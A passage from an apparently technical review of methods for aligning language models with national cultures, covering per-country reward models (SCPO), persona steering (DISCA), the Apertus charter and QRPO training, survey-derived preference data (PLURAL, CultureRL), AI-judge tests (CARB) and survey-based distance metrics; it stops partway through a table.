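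Models seem to have more knowledge of a place than they use unprompted. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English questions that named the culture with local-language questions that did not, and found that naming the culture gave better results. Putting a single local word, such as a dish or a currency, before the local-language question sharply reduced the gap. However, naming a culture may also make the answers more uniform and more stereotyped.

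### A reward model for each country

With a reward model for each country, a provider can pick the best of several answers from a shared model, or use the reward scores in training. But it is difficult to get enough local data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) proposes SCPO, a method that concentrates on the local data most likely to be informative. The paper uses PRISM's ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

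SCPO starts from a general reward model, trained on broad preference data, which gives answers a score *r_g*. For each local preference pair, it calculates how likely the general model would be to choose the answer that the local annotator preferred, *y_w*, over the rejected one, *y_l*. It keeps the pair only if that probability is below a threshold τ:

$$\sigma\big(r_g(x,y_w)-r_g(x,y_l)\big)<\tau$$

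With τ at 0.5, only the pairs on which the general model disagrees with the annotator remain. The reasoning is that pairs on which everyone agrees, such as a clear answer against a garbled one, teach the model nothing about the country. SCPO then gives each remaining pair a weight:

$$W=\min\left(e^{\,(r_g(x,y_w)-r_g(x,y_l))/T},\;1\right)$$

Training multiplies the usual reward-model loss for the pair by *W*. The temperature *T* controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows. At *T* = 1, if the general model scores the rejected answer 0.5 higher, the weight is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If it scores that answer 3 higher, the weight is e^(−3), or 0.05, so it takes about twelve such pairs to count as much as one pair with the smaller disagreement.

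The researchers tested the method on a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, using participants who had not contributed to the training data. The table shows average accuracy over the seven countries.

| Method | All test pairs | Pairs on which the general model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no local training | 58.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| Plain fine-tuning on all local pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
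| Filtering alone | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting alone | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Extra weight for sharp disagreements | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| SCPO with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone did worse than guessing. The new model trained only on pairs that the general model had gotten wrong, so it learned to reverse the general model's choices, even where local people agreed with them. Judging from the averages, it was right on only about 35 percent of the pairs where local people and the general model agreed.

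SCPO's lead over plain fine-tuning is 1.3 points, and that may overstate its advantage. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no separate data for choosing the settings, so the researchers appear to have tuned the settings on the test results. The tuned threshold of 0.7 also lets in pairs on which the general model mildly agrees. These made up about three in ten of the pairs kept and carry full weight. On Tülu 3, a larger and newer reward model, tuned SCPO scored 61.8 percent, while the untrained general model scored 62.6 percent. Results were better on GlobalOpinionQA, a survey-based test, where the average score rose from 83.0 to 89.7. But that average covers only four countries, and the researchers had left out New Zealand and Israel because plain fine-tuning had done better there.

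### Are sharp disagreements noise?

SCPO's weights are based on the assumption that a sharp disagreement with the general model is more likely to be a slip or an extreme opinion than a real feature of the country. Oh and colleagues argue that, if some annotations are errors, the most likely errors are choices that contradict a strong general preference. This reasoning is sound if countries rarely differ strongly from the general model, but whether they do is the question in dispute.

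Suppose that nearly everyone in a devout country prefers the religious reply to the bereaved user, but the general model scores the secular reply 3 points higher. The pair that best distinguishes the country then gets a weight of 0.05, while a pair reflecting a slight local preference for formal wording gets 0.61.

The paper's examples are mixed. One of the most divergent answers, about slicing a cheesecake, breaks off into computer code, which no culture is likely to prefer. In another example, a Canadian asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese. The general model strongly favoured a reply in which the chatbot claimed to be 58 and to have always wanted to learn a language. The participant sensibly preferred an ordinary answer, so the sharp disagreement exposed an error in the general model. At a temperature of 1, the participant's choice would get a weight of 0.002.

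The poor result from giving sharp disagreements extra weight seems to support SCPO's assumption, but the uneven weights could also explain it. They had no upper limit, so a pair with a gap of 6 counted about 400 times as much as one on which the general model agreed. That could disrupt training whatever the disagreements reflected. And results for New Zealand were best at a temperature of 4, where sharp disagreements keep much more of their weight.

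PRISM may also be a poor dataset for studying cultural disagreement. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, examined the reasons participants gave for their ratings in PRISM's conversations about values and controversies. Only 11.4 percent of the feedback mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. Most sharp disagreements in PRISM may therefore have little to do with culture, and reducing their weight may do little harm. The same formula could do much more harm when applied to data collected specifically on contested values. A developer can check by asking several more local people to judge the sharpest disagreements, then restore full weight to those on which they side with the original annotator.

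### Adjusting the answer without training

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCA, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. DISCA represents a country by four personas: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and the country's average adult. Each persona is a short description, based on World Values Survey data, that covers ten traits, including religiousness, trust in strangers and national pride.

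The researchers mainly tested DISCA on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The model judges each dilemma under each persona and once with no persona, and software reads how strongly it favours each of the two options. DISCA then works in three steps:

- It averages the four personas' scores, sometimes blending in the score without a persona.
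- It looks for a small adjustment that no persona strongly opposes, and shrinks it if two separate searches give different results.
- After the first 50 dilemmas, it mixes in a running average of its earlier scores for that country.

The measure of misalignment is the distance between the model's preferences and the population's on six attributes, such as age and the number of lives:

$$M=\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6}(m_d-h_d)^2}$$

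Here *m_d* is how often the model spares one side, for instance the young, and *h_d* is how often people in a given country do. Over 20 countries, DISCA reduced misalignment, *M*, by 10 to 24 percent on six of the seven models and by 3 percent on the smallest. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, *M* fell from 0.454 to 0.346. When a prompt described the country's average values instead, *M* was 0.452.

However, much of the improvement was not specific to the country. When the researchers gave DISCA personas from a different country chosen at random, misalignment rose from 0.356 to 0.357 on one model and from 0.395 to 0.412 on a larger one. The running average helps explain this, because by the last of a country's 310 dilemmas it made up 93 percent of the score, whichever attribute the dilemma concerned. This made the model's answers more alike and less extreme, and moderate answers do well on the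 misalignment measure. On four of the seven models, shrinking the original scores by one fixed factor worked better than DISCA, although the researchers had picked that factor using the human answers. Removing the adjustment based on disagreement, which gives DISCA its name, lowered misalignment slightly on every model.

DISCA needs a score for each possible answer, which commercial services often do not provide. When the task is to write a passage, it can only choose among passages the model has already written. DISCA took about 3.6 times as long as an ordinary answer. The survey data cover only about 66 countries and territories. On two other tests of cultural values, naming the country or taking a plain average of the personas worked better than DISCA.

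General survey profiles may also be poor guides to people's priorities in particular situations. Yao and colleagues collected value questionnaires and answers to concrete dilemmas from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a given situation only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. DISCA also does not protect every group within a country. In tests on two models, at least one persona was worse off in just over half the dilemmas, by the method's own internal measure.

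### Deciding which society a user belongs to

Any method that gives different countries different answers needs a way to decide which country's answers a user should get. A provider can use the account's country, the IP address, the language, the institution that supplies the app, or what the user says. An IP address shows roughly where a device is, unless the user hides it, but not where its owner grew up.

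A user's language is a weak clue to their society when many countries share that language. *Location Not Found* (2026), a test of questions whose answers depend on the place, lists 20 countries for Spanish and seven each for English and French. Even a simple question in English, such as what the legal drinking age is, has several correct answers.

A model can also infer a user's background from clues in the conversation, such as a mention of a French shop or the format of a phone number. But *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that models don't always use what they infer. A model might infer that a user is French and still give a temperature as 104 °F instead of 40 °C.

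Much of the difficulty comes from treating a user's society as a single fact. A Brazilian visiting Riyadh needs to know Saudi law and the Saudi emergency number, because these depend on where she is. If she is going to a funeral there, she needs to know the mourners' customs. Her religious views do not change when she travels, so if she writes about a death in her family, her location should not decide whether the reply mentions God. A system that adapts every answer to her location would get that last reply wrong, and one that relied on the country on her account could give her the wrong emergency number.

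For migrants, the clues to culture often conflict permanently. To decide who counted as a member of a culture, Yao and colleagues combined nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, length of residence, main language, family background and the person's own view. They accepted only people for whom these were consistent. That is reasonable for a study of four cultures, but it tends to exclude people with ties to more than one. A model built on such data would therefore have the least information about the users whose culture is hardest to identify.

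Values can differ widely within a country. On one questionnaire, Yao and colleagues found an average difference of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. Chance variation in small groups may inflate the first figure. Even so, identifying a user's country correctly may do little for a user who belongs to a minority.

Sorting users more finely requires more sensitive information about them. Sun and colleagues built a router that can take a user's religion as an input, and they acknowledge that such details may be missing, wrong or private. In a country that punishes people for leaving their religion, a stored guess about a user's beliefs could endanger that person. Dao-Sy and colleagues say that a system must never infer a person's values from nationality, and should prefer what users say about themselves.

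When users have said nothing, the provider has to weigh the benefit of a correct guess against the harm of a wrong one. If a correct guess improves on the general default by *G* and a wrong one is worse than it by *L*, guessing pays only when the probability of being right is above

$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a wrong guess does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system needs to be more than 75 percent sure of a guess before acting on it. It can easily be that sure about units of measurement, where a wrong guess does little harm, but seldom about religion.

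Some people also need two societies' norms in the same answer. A woman in Oslo whose parents came from Pakistan might ask how to tell them that she is moving in with her boyfriend. An answer based on Norwegian norms could understate what the news will mean to her parents, and one based on Pakistani norms could treat her decision as the problem. She can explain both sides in a sentence or two, which gives the model more information than any country setting.

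## Using surveys, charters and AI judges in place of human ratings

Whether a provider trains one model or many, it has to find out which answers each society prefers, and asking people is slow and expensive. The Swiss model Apertus, for example, was trained on about 453,000 prompts, and its developers scored at least ten answers to each. About 73,000 of the prompts were controversial. Rating ten answers to each of those, at one minute per answer, would take a person about 12,000 hours. At the £9 an hour that PRISM paid, one rating of each answer would cost about £110,000, and considerably more at Swiss wages.

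That sum is still modest for a project that used up to 4,096 processors for three months, so time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Many of the answers come from the model being trained, so every new version needs new ratings. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each update has to wait for their scores, which annotators can't provide within seconds, at any hour, in four national languages.

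Providers have three substitutes, which they often combine.

| Substitute | What people contribute | What a model does |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Opinions on fixed questions, from thousands of respondents | Writes realistic questions, and answers that express those opinions |
| Charter | General principles | Applies the principles to particular answers |
| AI judge | The human preferences that the judge absorbed in its own training | Scores every answer |

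In each case, a model decides whether an actual answer suits the society, a step that native speakers performed for CARE.

### How Apertus uses its charter

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. They think ready-made reward models work well for questions on which people share standards of quality, but don't account for the values of a particular population. They therefore used a ready-made reward model to score the answers to 380,537 prompts. For the other 72,698, where a person's moral or political outlook would affect the answer, an AI judge scored the answers against the Swiss AI Charter.

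The team wrote the charter itself and planned to open it later to other institutions and communities. It has 11 articles with 68 clauses. Many of these would suit a model anywhere, such as those on accuracy, courtesy and refusing dangerous requests. Others come from Swiss political tradition. Under article 7, the model should build consensus, prefer local and decentralized solutions, and encourage careful steps over abrupt change, and under article 3 it should avoid taking sides too soon.

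Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted the prompts. It matched the labels of volunteers from the two universities 73 percent of the time, while two volunteers agreed 66 percent of the time. The model therefore sorted the prompts about as well as people did, but the boundary is vague. The bereaved user's message, "I'm struggling with a loss", mentions neither politics nor religion, so it could easily go to the general reward model, and then the charter would play no part in scoring the answers.

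Five Llama and Qwen models then wrote answers to the controversial prompts. To vary the answers, the researchers had the models adopt invented personas from a collection of 200,000, or a persona modelled on the charter. Apertus, after supervised fine-tuning, added ten answers per prompt.

Qwen3-32B also served as the judge. The researchers gave it the full charter, the question and one answer, and asked it to rate the answer from 1 to 9, adding "Don't think or explain." They then averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If it gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the answer scored 7.4. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs, which had worked slightly better in tests.

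Those tests had a serious gap because they did not check whether the judge could choose between two well-written answers that favour different values, which was the reason for having a charter. The researchers had Qwen3-32B spoil good answers step by step, for instance by adding wrong dates, typing errors or contradictions, and checked whether the judge scored the spoiled versions lower. The model was told to make each answer "objectively worse in quality, not just different in content". Qwen3-32B was also used at every stage, from sorting the prompts to testing the judge. If it has a blind spot, on Taiwan for example, these steps would probably not reveal it.

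### Training on ranks with QRPO

The team trained Apertus on these scores with quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO). DPO needs pairs of answers to cancel the prompt-dependent term in its equation for the reward. QRPO instead makes that term easy to calculate, by replacing an answer's score with its rank among answers from the reference model, in this case the ten from Apertus:

$$R_q(x,y)=\frac{\text{number of reference answers that score no higher than }y}{10}$$

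Suppose the judge gives the ten reference answers 4.2, 4.9, 5.3, 5.6, 6.0, 6.2, 6.5, 6.8, 7.1 and 7.9. A new answer that scores 7.0 equals or beats eight of them, so its rank is 0.8. The loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\left(R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z_q-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2,\qquad Z_q=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

For any prompt, the reference model's answers are spread evenly over the ranks from 0 to 1. *Z_q* is the average of e^(r/β) over that range, so it has the same value for every prompt. Training can then use individual answers instead of pairs.

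The loss reaches zero when the trained model's probability for the answer is e^(R_q/β)/Z_q times the reference model's. The researchers divided β by the length of the answer, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that value, the targets are as follows.

| Rank of the answer | Target probability, compared with the reference model |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33 times as high |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times as high |
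| 0.8 | one twenty-fourth |
| 0.5 | about one 500,000th |

Training moves toward these targets in small steps and stops well before reaching them. Even an answer that the judge preferred to most others becomes less likely, and only the highest-ranked answers become much more likely.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the answers were. In the example, a score of 7.1 instead of 7.0 would raise the rank to 0.9 and change the target from a large decrease to a small increase. If all ten reference answers to a question about euthanasia were equally balanced, chance differences in the judge's scores would still spread them over the whole scale. The method therefore depends heavily on a judge that can make fine distinctions. In tests of general performance, QRPO did about as well as DPO on the smaller Apertus model and better on the larger one.

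### What Swiss residents agreed to

Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, recruiting them through Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Respondents read each article and marked how far chatbots should follow it, from "Always/definitely yes" to "Always/definitely not". Average agreement was 97.3 percent, and the lowest for any article was 92.6 percent. These rates exclude people who chose "Neutral/Unsure"; with them included, about 91 percent agreed.

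| Article | Definitely yes | Definitely or probably yes |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3% | 97.8% |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | 87.1% | 96.8% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6% | 92.5% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 87.5% |
| 9. Long-term orientation | 59.5% | 86.0% |

(The detailed percentages fit about 185 respondents better than 163, so they may include people who failed an attention check. The difference is too small to matter.)

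The survey shows that the charter contains little that Swiss residents reject, which is useful for a developer to know. Hernández-Cano and colleagues concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but few people anywhere want a chatbot that is inaccurate, rude or dangerous. Without a comparison group in, say, Austria or Brazil, the survey can't show that any of the values are particularly Swiss. Respondents also gave each article a single mark, so someone who values consensus but thinks that climate change calls for abrupt action could not accept one clause of article 7 and reject another. Respondents could not propose principles either, unlike the Americans who helped write a charter for Anthropic's experiment.

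In a second task, respondents ranked the 11 articles by importance. This task is more informative because it forced them to choose. Knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin, and preventing harm and human agency also ranked high. Collective decision-making, long-term orientation and resolving value conflicts came near the bottom, so the article that owes most to Swiss political tradition was among those ranked lowest. The judge received the charter without this ranking.

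People can also agree on principles but disagree sharply about cases. In 2009, 57.5 percent of Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets. People on both sides could endorse the charter's clauses on respect for other cultures, fundamental rights and democratic decisions. If a user asks whether the ban was fair, those clauses support several answers, and Qwen3-32B has to select one. The team would have to show Swiss residents the competing answers to learn what they think about such cases.

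### What changed in version 1.5

In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a set of slides from May 2026, the project's co-leader, Imanol Schlag, described Apertus's behaviour as "trained without direct human feedback". People's judgements still shaped Apertus indirectly, though probably few of those people were Swiss. The ready-made reward model had learned from 26 million preference pairs selected by people and AI systems together, and the makers of Llama and Qwen had also used human preferences.

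Schlag also described the judges as a "diversity of strong open-weight AI models", whereas the charter scores for the first version came from Qwen3-32B alone. Using several judges makes a project less dependent on one company's model, although models trained on similar data may share biases.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released Apertus 1.5 on July 24. It can process images and audio, and it is better at reasoning, following instructions and using software tools. Public AI, Apertus's official international provider, says in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the new version "strengthens adherence" to the charter, which the team has renamed the Apertus Charter. Public AI gives no measurements to support this. The documentation for the smaller model, Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, mentions an improved post-training recipe and refers readers to the charter for the model's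 principles, but leaves the details to a technical report.

### Turning survey respondents into preference pairs

A charter states principles that people can share, so it is a poor source of information about how they differ. Surveys are better for this, and the large ones have careful national samples that few annotation projects can match. But survey answers are choices such as "agree" rather than replies a chatbot could give. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to get from these choices to chatbot replies when they built PLURAL, a dataset meant as an alternative to Community Alignment.

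The researchers started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 of its 59 groups of questions, all about how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal beliefs and practices, such as belief in God. The first release uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, chosen to match that country's population by sex, age and education.

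For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic details and survey answers. It wrote five situations in which that person might ask a chatbot for advice, each with two responses, one of which the person should prefer. A second step expanded these responses to match a chatbot's usual style. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 pairs of responses, though 2,000 people, 41 question groups and five situations make 410,000.

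In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer, which a language model based on a survey response, firmly advises against it. The survey asks about unofficial strikes only in general terms, so a respondent who said she would never join one may have been thinking of a dispute about pay rather than physical danger.

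Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand and found that 49 were faithful to the survey answers. A few contained mistakes about the country, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The check doesn't show whether people in those countries would choose the answer labelled as preferred. The sample is also small. A hundred people can match a country's mix of ages and schooling, but the margin of error is still about 10 percentage points on a question that divides the country evenly.

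The researchers then used DPO to train a separate Llama 3.1 8B adapter for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models on 900 everyday dilemmas, such as whether bonuses should be equal or depend on merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's profile in GLOBE, the study of managers' values. The table gives the average error for India on a scale from 1 to 7.

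| Training data | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.30 |
| 5,000 pairs written for invented Indian personas | 1.21 |
| 5,000 pairs written from survey answers | 1.07 |
| About 18,000 pairs written from survey answers | 0.94 |

Real survey answers therefore added information that the language models could not supply from their general knowledge of India. Across the five countries, the error fell by between 15.7 percent (Japan) and 27.7 percent (India). Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by at most 6.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The method helped less on two Qwen models tuned for Brazil, reducing the error by 6 to 7 percent.

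People from three of the countries also compared answers from the tuned and original models and said which was more typical of values in their country. They chose the tuned model with a probability of 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked 36 dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the preference may be weaker in ordinary use. Most of the Indian and Brazilian evaluators were men, and more than half were under 30. People can also be wrong about what their compatriots think, as the Saudi study of women's work showed. The researchers did ask which answer fitted the evaluators' own values, but did not analyse the replies.

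The dataset has no minimum ethical standard for the views it includes. If respondents thought that bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to a job than women, the language models wrote answers defending those views. Agarwal and colleagues left others to decide how to handle these answers. The tuned models changed little on gender equality, possibly because of Llama's earlier safety training. A developer who wants to keep some behaviour fixed everywhere should remove pairs containing such answers before training instead of relying on the starting model to limit their effect.

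### Rewarding answers that fit survey norms

PLURAL uses surveys to write examples, while *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to score what the model writes. The researchers identified World Values Survey questions whose most common answer differs between countries, and had GPT-4o select those closely tied to cultural values. Software grouped the resulting 62 questions into eight themes, such as religion, gender roles and work. For each country, the researchers turned the most common answer to each question into a norm. One Iraqi norm is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

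The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 500 questions for each of nine countries. For every question, software found the closest theme and retrieved the country's norms on it. GPT-4o-mini then compared the model's answer with those norms:

- It gave +1 if the answer supported at least one norm and contradicted none.
- It gave −1 if the answer contradicted any norm, whatever else it said.
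- It gave 0 if the answer was unrelated or evasive.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The table shows averages of the published results for the nine countries. The first column measures how closely the model's answers to the World Values Survey match the country's, where 100 is a perfect match. The second measures the distance from the country's published scores on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, so lower is better.

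| Method | World Values Survey match | Distance from Hofstede scores |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5 | 246 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one model per country | 75.9 | 164 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 79.5 | 120 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one model for all | 79.5 | 135 |
| CultureRL, one model for all | 82.8 | 118 |

CultureRL beat supervised fine-tuning in both settings. The first column is weaker evidence than the second because its test comes from the same survey as the norms. CultureRL also won most comparisons on open-ended questions, but GPT-4o was given the survey norms when it judged them. That result shows that the model learned to express the norms, which is what the researchers had rewarded.

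The reward is cruder than the survey. If 55 percent of a country gives one answer and 45 percent another, a model response that supports the minority view gets −1. A balanced response can also lose points for including the minority's side.

In one published example, someone asks whether people who have cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model tuned for Iraq answered "Yes" and explained that family is very important in Iraqi culture. The supervised model acknowledged that the person might feel conflicted. Zhao and colleagues present the first answer as better because it is more decisive and closer to Iraqi values. But some people cut off their families because of violence, and an answer that endorses the norm can harm them, as it can the gay teenager.

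To check the judge, the researchers labelled 101 answers by hand, and GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched 81 percent of the labels. With so few answers, the true rate could be from about 74 to 89 percent. All the labels concerned Chinese norms, so the judge's accuracy on Iraqi or Bangladeshi norms is unknown.

### Blurred countries and disturbed facts

Both projects depend on survey answers containing enough information to make a model behave like people from a particular country. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues found that training on World Values Survey data alone can make a model portray different cultures' norms as more alike and can interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding encyclopedia text and descriptions of social situations made the portrayals more distinct, though the effect on other tasks varied.

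Agarwal and colleagues found that their own models also blurred the differences between countries. On the GLOBE scale, the five countries differ by an average of 0.49 points, but the five tuned models differed by only 0.09, or 18 percent as much. Training for India reduced the error by 0.36 points, so most of that model's change must have been common to all five. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from moving away from Llama's usual answers, and a smaller part from learning about India.

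The pairs of preferred and rejected answers seem to contain more information than the models learned. Simple software could identify a respondent's country from the differences between the two answers 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent from the original survey answers and 20 percent by guessing. Supervised fine-tuning preserved up to 30 percent of the differences between countries after two passes through the data, more than DPO did.

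In CultureRL, one model trained on all nine countries matched the survey better than nine models trained on one country each. Part of the gain may come from a general skill, such as giving a definite answer instead of avoiding the question. The shared model also had nine times as many training questions, which could explain the gain equally well.

Agarwal and colleagues found no damage to factual knowledge. The Brazilian version scored 63.7 percent on a standard exam of general knowledge, compared with 63.2 percent before training. Such an exam can't show whether the model now makes more mistakes about Brazil itself, so a developer should also test it on local facts.

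### How well AI judges recognize culture

PLURAL's tests, CultureRL's rewards and Apertus's charter scores all rely on a model to recognize what suits a culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with CARB, a set of 8,576 items in ten languages, with each language representing one culture. For each item, a reward model or AI judge has to pick the one suitable answer out of four. Models given information about a different culture wrote the wrong answers.

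The best judge, a large Qwen3 model, was right 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, from the generation before Apertus's judge, and 25 percent for guessing. Judges did best on safety and worst on values, the subject for which a developer most needs a local judge. Their accuracy on values also varied most between cultures.

The researchers then tested what the scores depended on. They took 100 items each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and changed the answers in four ways. One change replaced the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name. In an invented example, an answer about Chinese funerals might now recommend bright red clothes. A good judge should score such an answer much lower. The other three changes removed the culture's name, translated the answer or rephrased it, and should have made little difference to the score.

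The three strongest of the ten systems tested behaved as they should, but the other seven reacted more to the superficial changes than to the wrong fact. Training with such a judge could teach a model to write "in Chinese culture" more often without giving better advice about China. Some systems also favoured English when they scored translations of the same answer, which could disadvantage speakers of other languages. The test covered everyday cultural knowledge, where one answer is correct. Errors about values would be harder to detect.

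A better judge seems to produce a better model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same model with 17 reward models and found that CARB scores predicted more than 60 percent of the variation in its results on cultural tests, while scores on a general test translated from English predicted less than 10 percent. A developer who picks a judge by its general ranking may therefore miss the one that would produce the best results on cultural tests.

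The CARB researchers address this by training the judge to write out its criteria for the culture before it gives a verdict. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on CARB from 62.6 to 78.8 percent, above every untrained judge, and made it less sensitive to superficial changes. Apertus's judge, by contrast, was told to give a number without thinking. Reasoning alone is not enough, since several judges that others had trained to reason, mostly about mathematics and code, did worse than ordinary ones. The improved judge also learned partly from data that the CARB researchers had prepared, so its lead may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

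### Where people should check

Developers can replace most human ratings and still keep some. If ten residents each judged the same 500 pairs of answers at two minutes per pair, the work would take about 170 hours, compared with 12,000 for scoring Apertus's controversial answers once. The residents' time is most useful where a model has to guess what people meant.

Developers who turn surveys into preference pairs can first check the generated training data. They can hide the labels on a random sample of pairs and ask residents similar to the survey respondents which answer they prefer. If people who said in the survey that they would never join an unofficial strike would still advise a factory worker to join one, the language model has misinterpreted their answers.

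When a developer uses a charter, residents should judge specific cases as well as principles. The developer can show them several good answers to a question on which two clauses conflict, such as the one about minarets, and ask which they would accept. Where most residents agree, their choices can become worked examples in the AI judge's instructions. If they split, the charter needs a rule for disagreement, because otherwise the outcome will depend on the judge's existing biases.

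Developers need to test the AI judge on pairs of answers that differ only in the values they favour. The test should cover every language and every large group in the country, and several people should rate each pair, so that developers can compare how often the judge agrees with people and how often people agree with one another. Changing the name of the culture, the language or the key fact, as in CARB, will show whether the judge relies on the right features. During training, people should first check the answers on which two different judges disagree, along with a few on which the judges agree, in case both make the same mistake.

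An overall agreement rate can hide an AI judge's most important errors. Suppose the judge agreed with German-speaking Swiss residents on 85 percent of pairs of outputs and with Italian speakers on 65 percent, even though Italian speakers agreed with one another as often as German speakers did. The average would look acceptable because German speakers are far more numerous. The developer should collect ratings from Italian speakers and use them in training, at least for the subjects on which the judge predicts their preferences poorly.

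## Testing whether the model fits the society

An AI judge that agrees with residents makes good training more likely, but the developer still has to test the finished model. It should run the same tests on the starting model to see what the training changed. It should also test the starting model with the country named in the prompt, since this worked better than training for one of the CARE models. The developer should write down in advance which results will count as success, because a project that runs thirty tests can usually find one on which the model improved.

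| Test | Material | Who or what judges | Compare the result with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | National survey items, in several formats and every local language | A distance between two spreads of answers | The distance between two random halves of the survey sample |
| Open-ended situations | Requests for advice that residents chose as realistic and contested | Residents, or an AI judge checked against them | Residents' own written answers |
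| Blind comparison | Answers from the old and new models, in random order | Local people who gave no training feedback | An even split |
| Minorities | All of the above, group by group | Members of each group | The same group's results before training |
| Facts and skills | Local facts, general exams, ordinary tasks, rules fixed everywhere | Answer keys and specialists | The starting model |
| Monitoring in use | Sampled conversations, complaints, changed settings | Residents and staff | Results from before release |

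Survey questions are the cheapest of these tests, and most published claims about a model's cultural fit depend on them.

### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

The usual method comes from Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. At Anthropic, they assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 came from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question they recorded the probability that a model gave each option (*P*) and the share of a country's respondents who chose it (*Q*). They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two:

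$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

*M* is the average of the two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The similarity score for a country is 1 minus the distance, averaged over all the questions.

In one question, people choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 83.08 percent of Russians chose it. If all other answers count as one option, the economy's share in *M* is 42.2 percent. The two divergences are then 0.69 and 0.51, their average is 0.60, and its square root is 0.78, so the similarity is 0.22. For the United States, where 41.2 percent chose the economy, the similarity is 0.55. The U.S. score is still mediocre because the model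 put nearly all its probability on one side of a question that divides Americans.

Overall, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak these languages. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond made its answers more similar to that country's, but sometimes by producing a caricature. About 31 percent of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42.1 percent say it is acceptable. When the model answered as a Russian, it gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 percent and "acceptable" a probability of 0.5 percent.

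### Matching the average and missing the spread

The Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so on a ten-point scale it treats a 9 and a 1 as equally wrong when the right answer is 10. The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. On a scale from 1 to 10, with *F(k)* as the share of answers at *k* or below, the normalized version is

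$$W=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

Suppose a third of the people in a country rate the importance of God in their lives at 1 and two-thirds rate it at 10.

| Who answers | Average | Distance from the people |
|---|---|---|
| The people | 7.0 | 0 |
| A model that always answers 7 | 7.0 | 0.44 |
| A model that answers 1 in 40 percent of cases and 10 in the rest | 6.4 | 0.07 |

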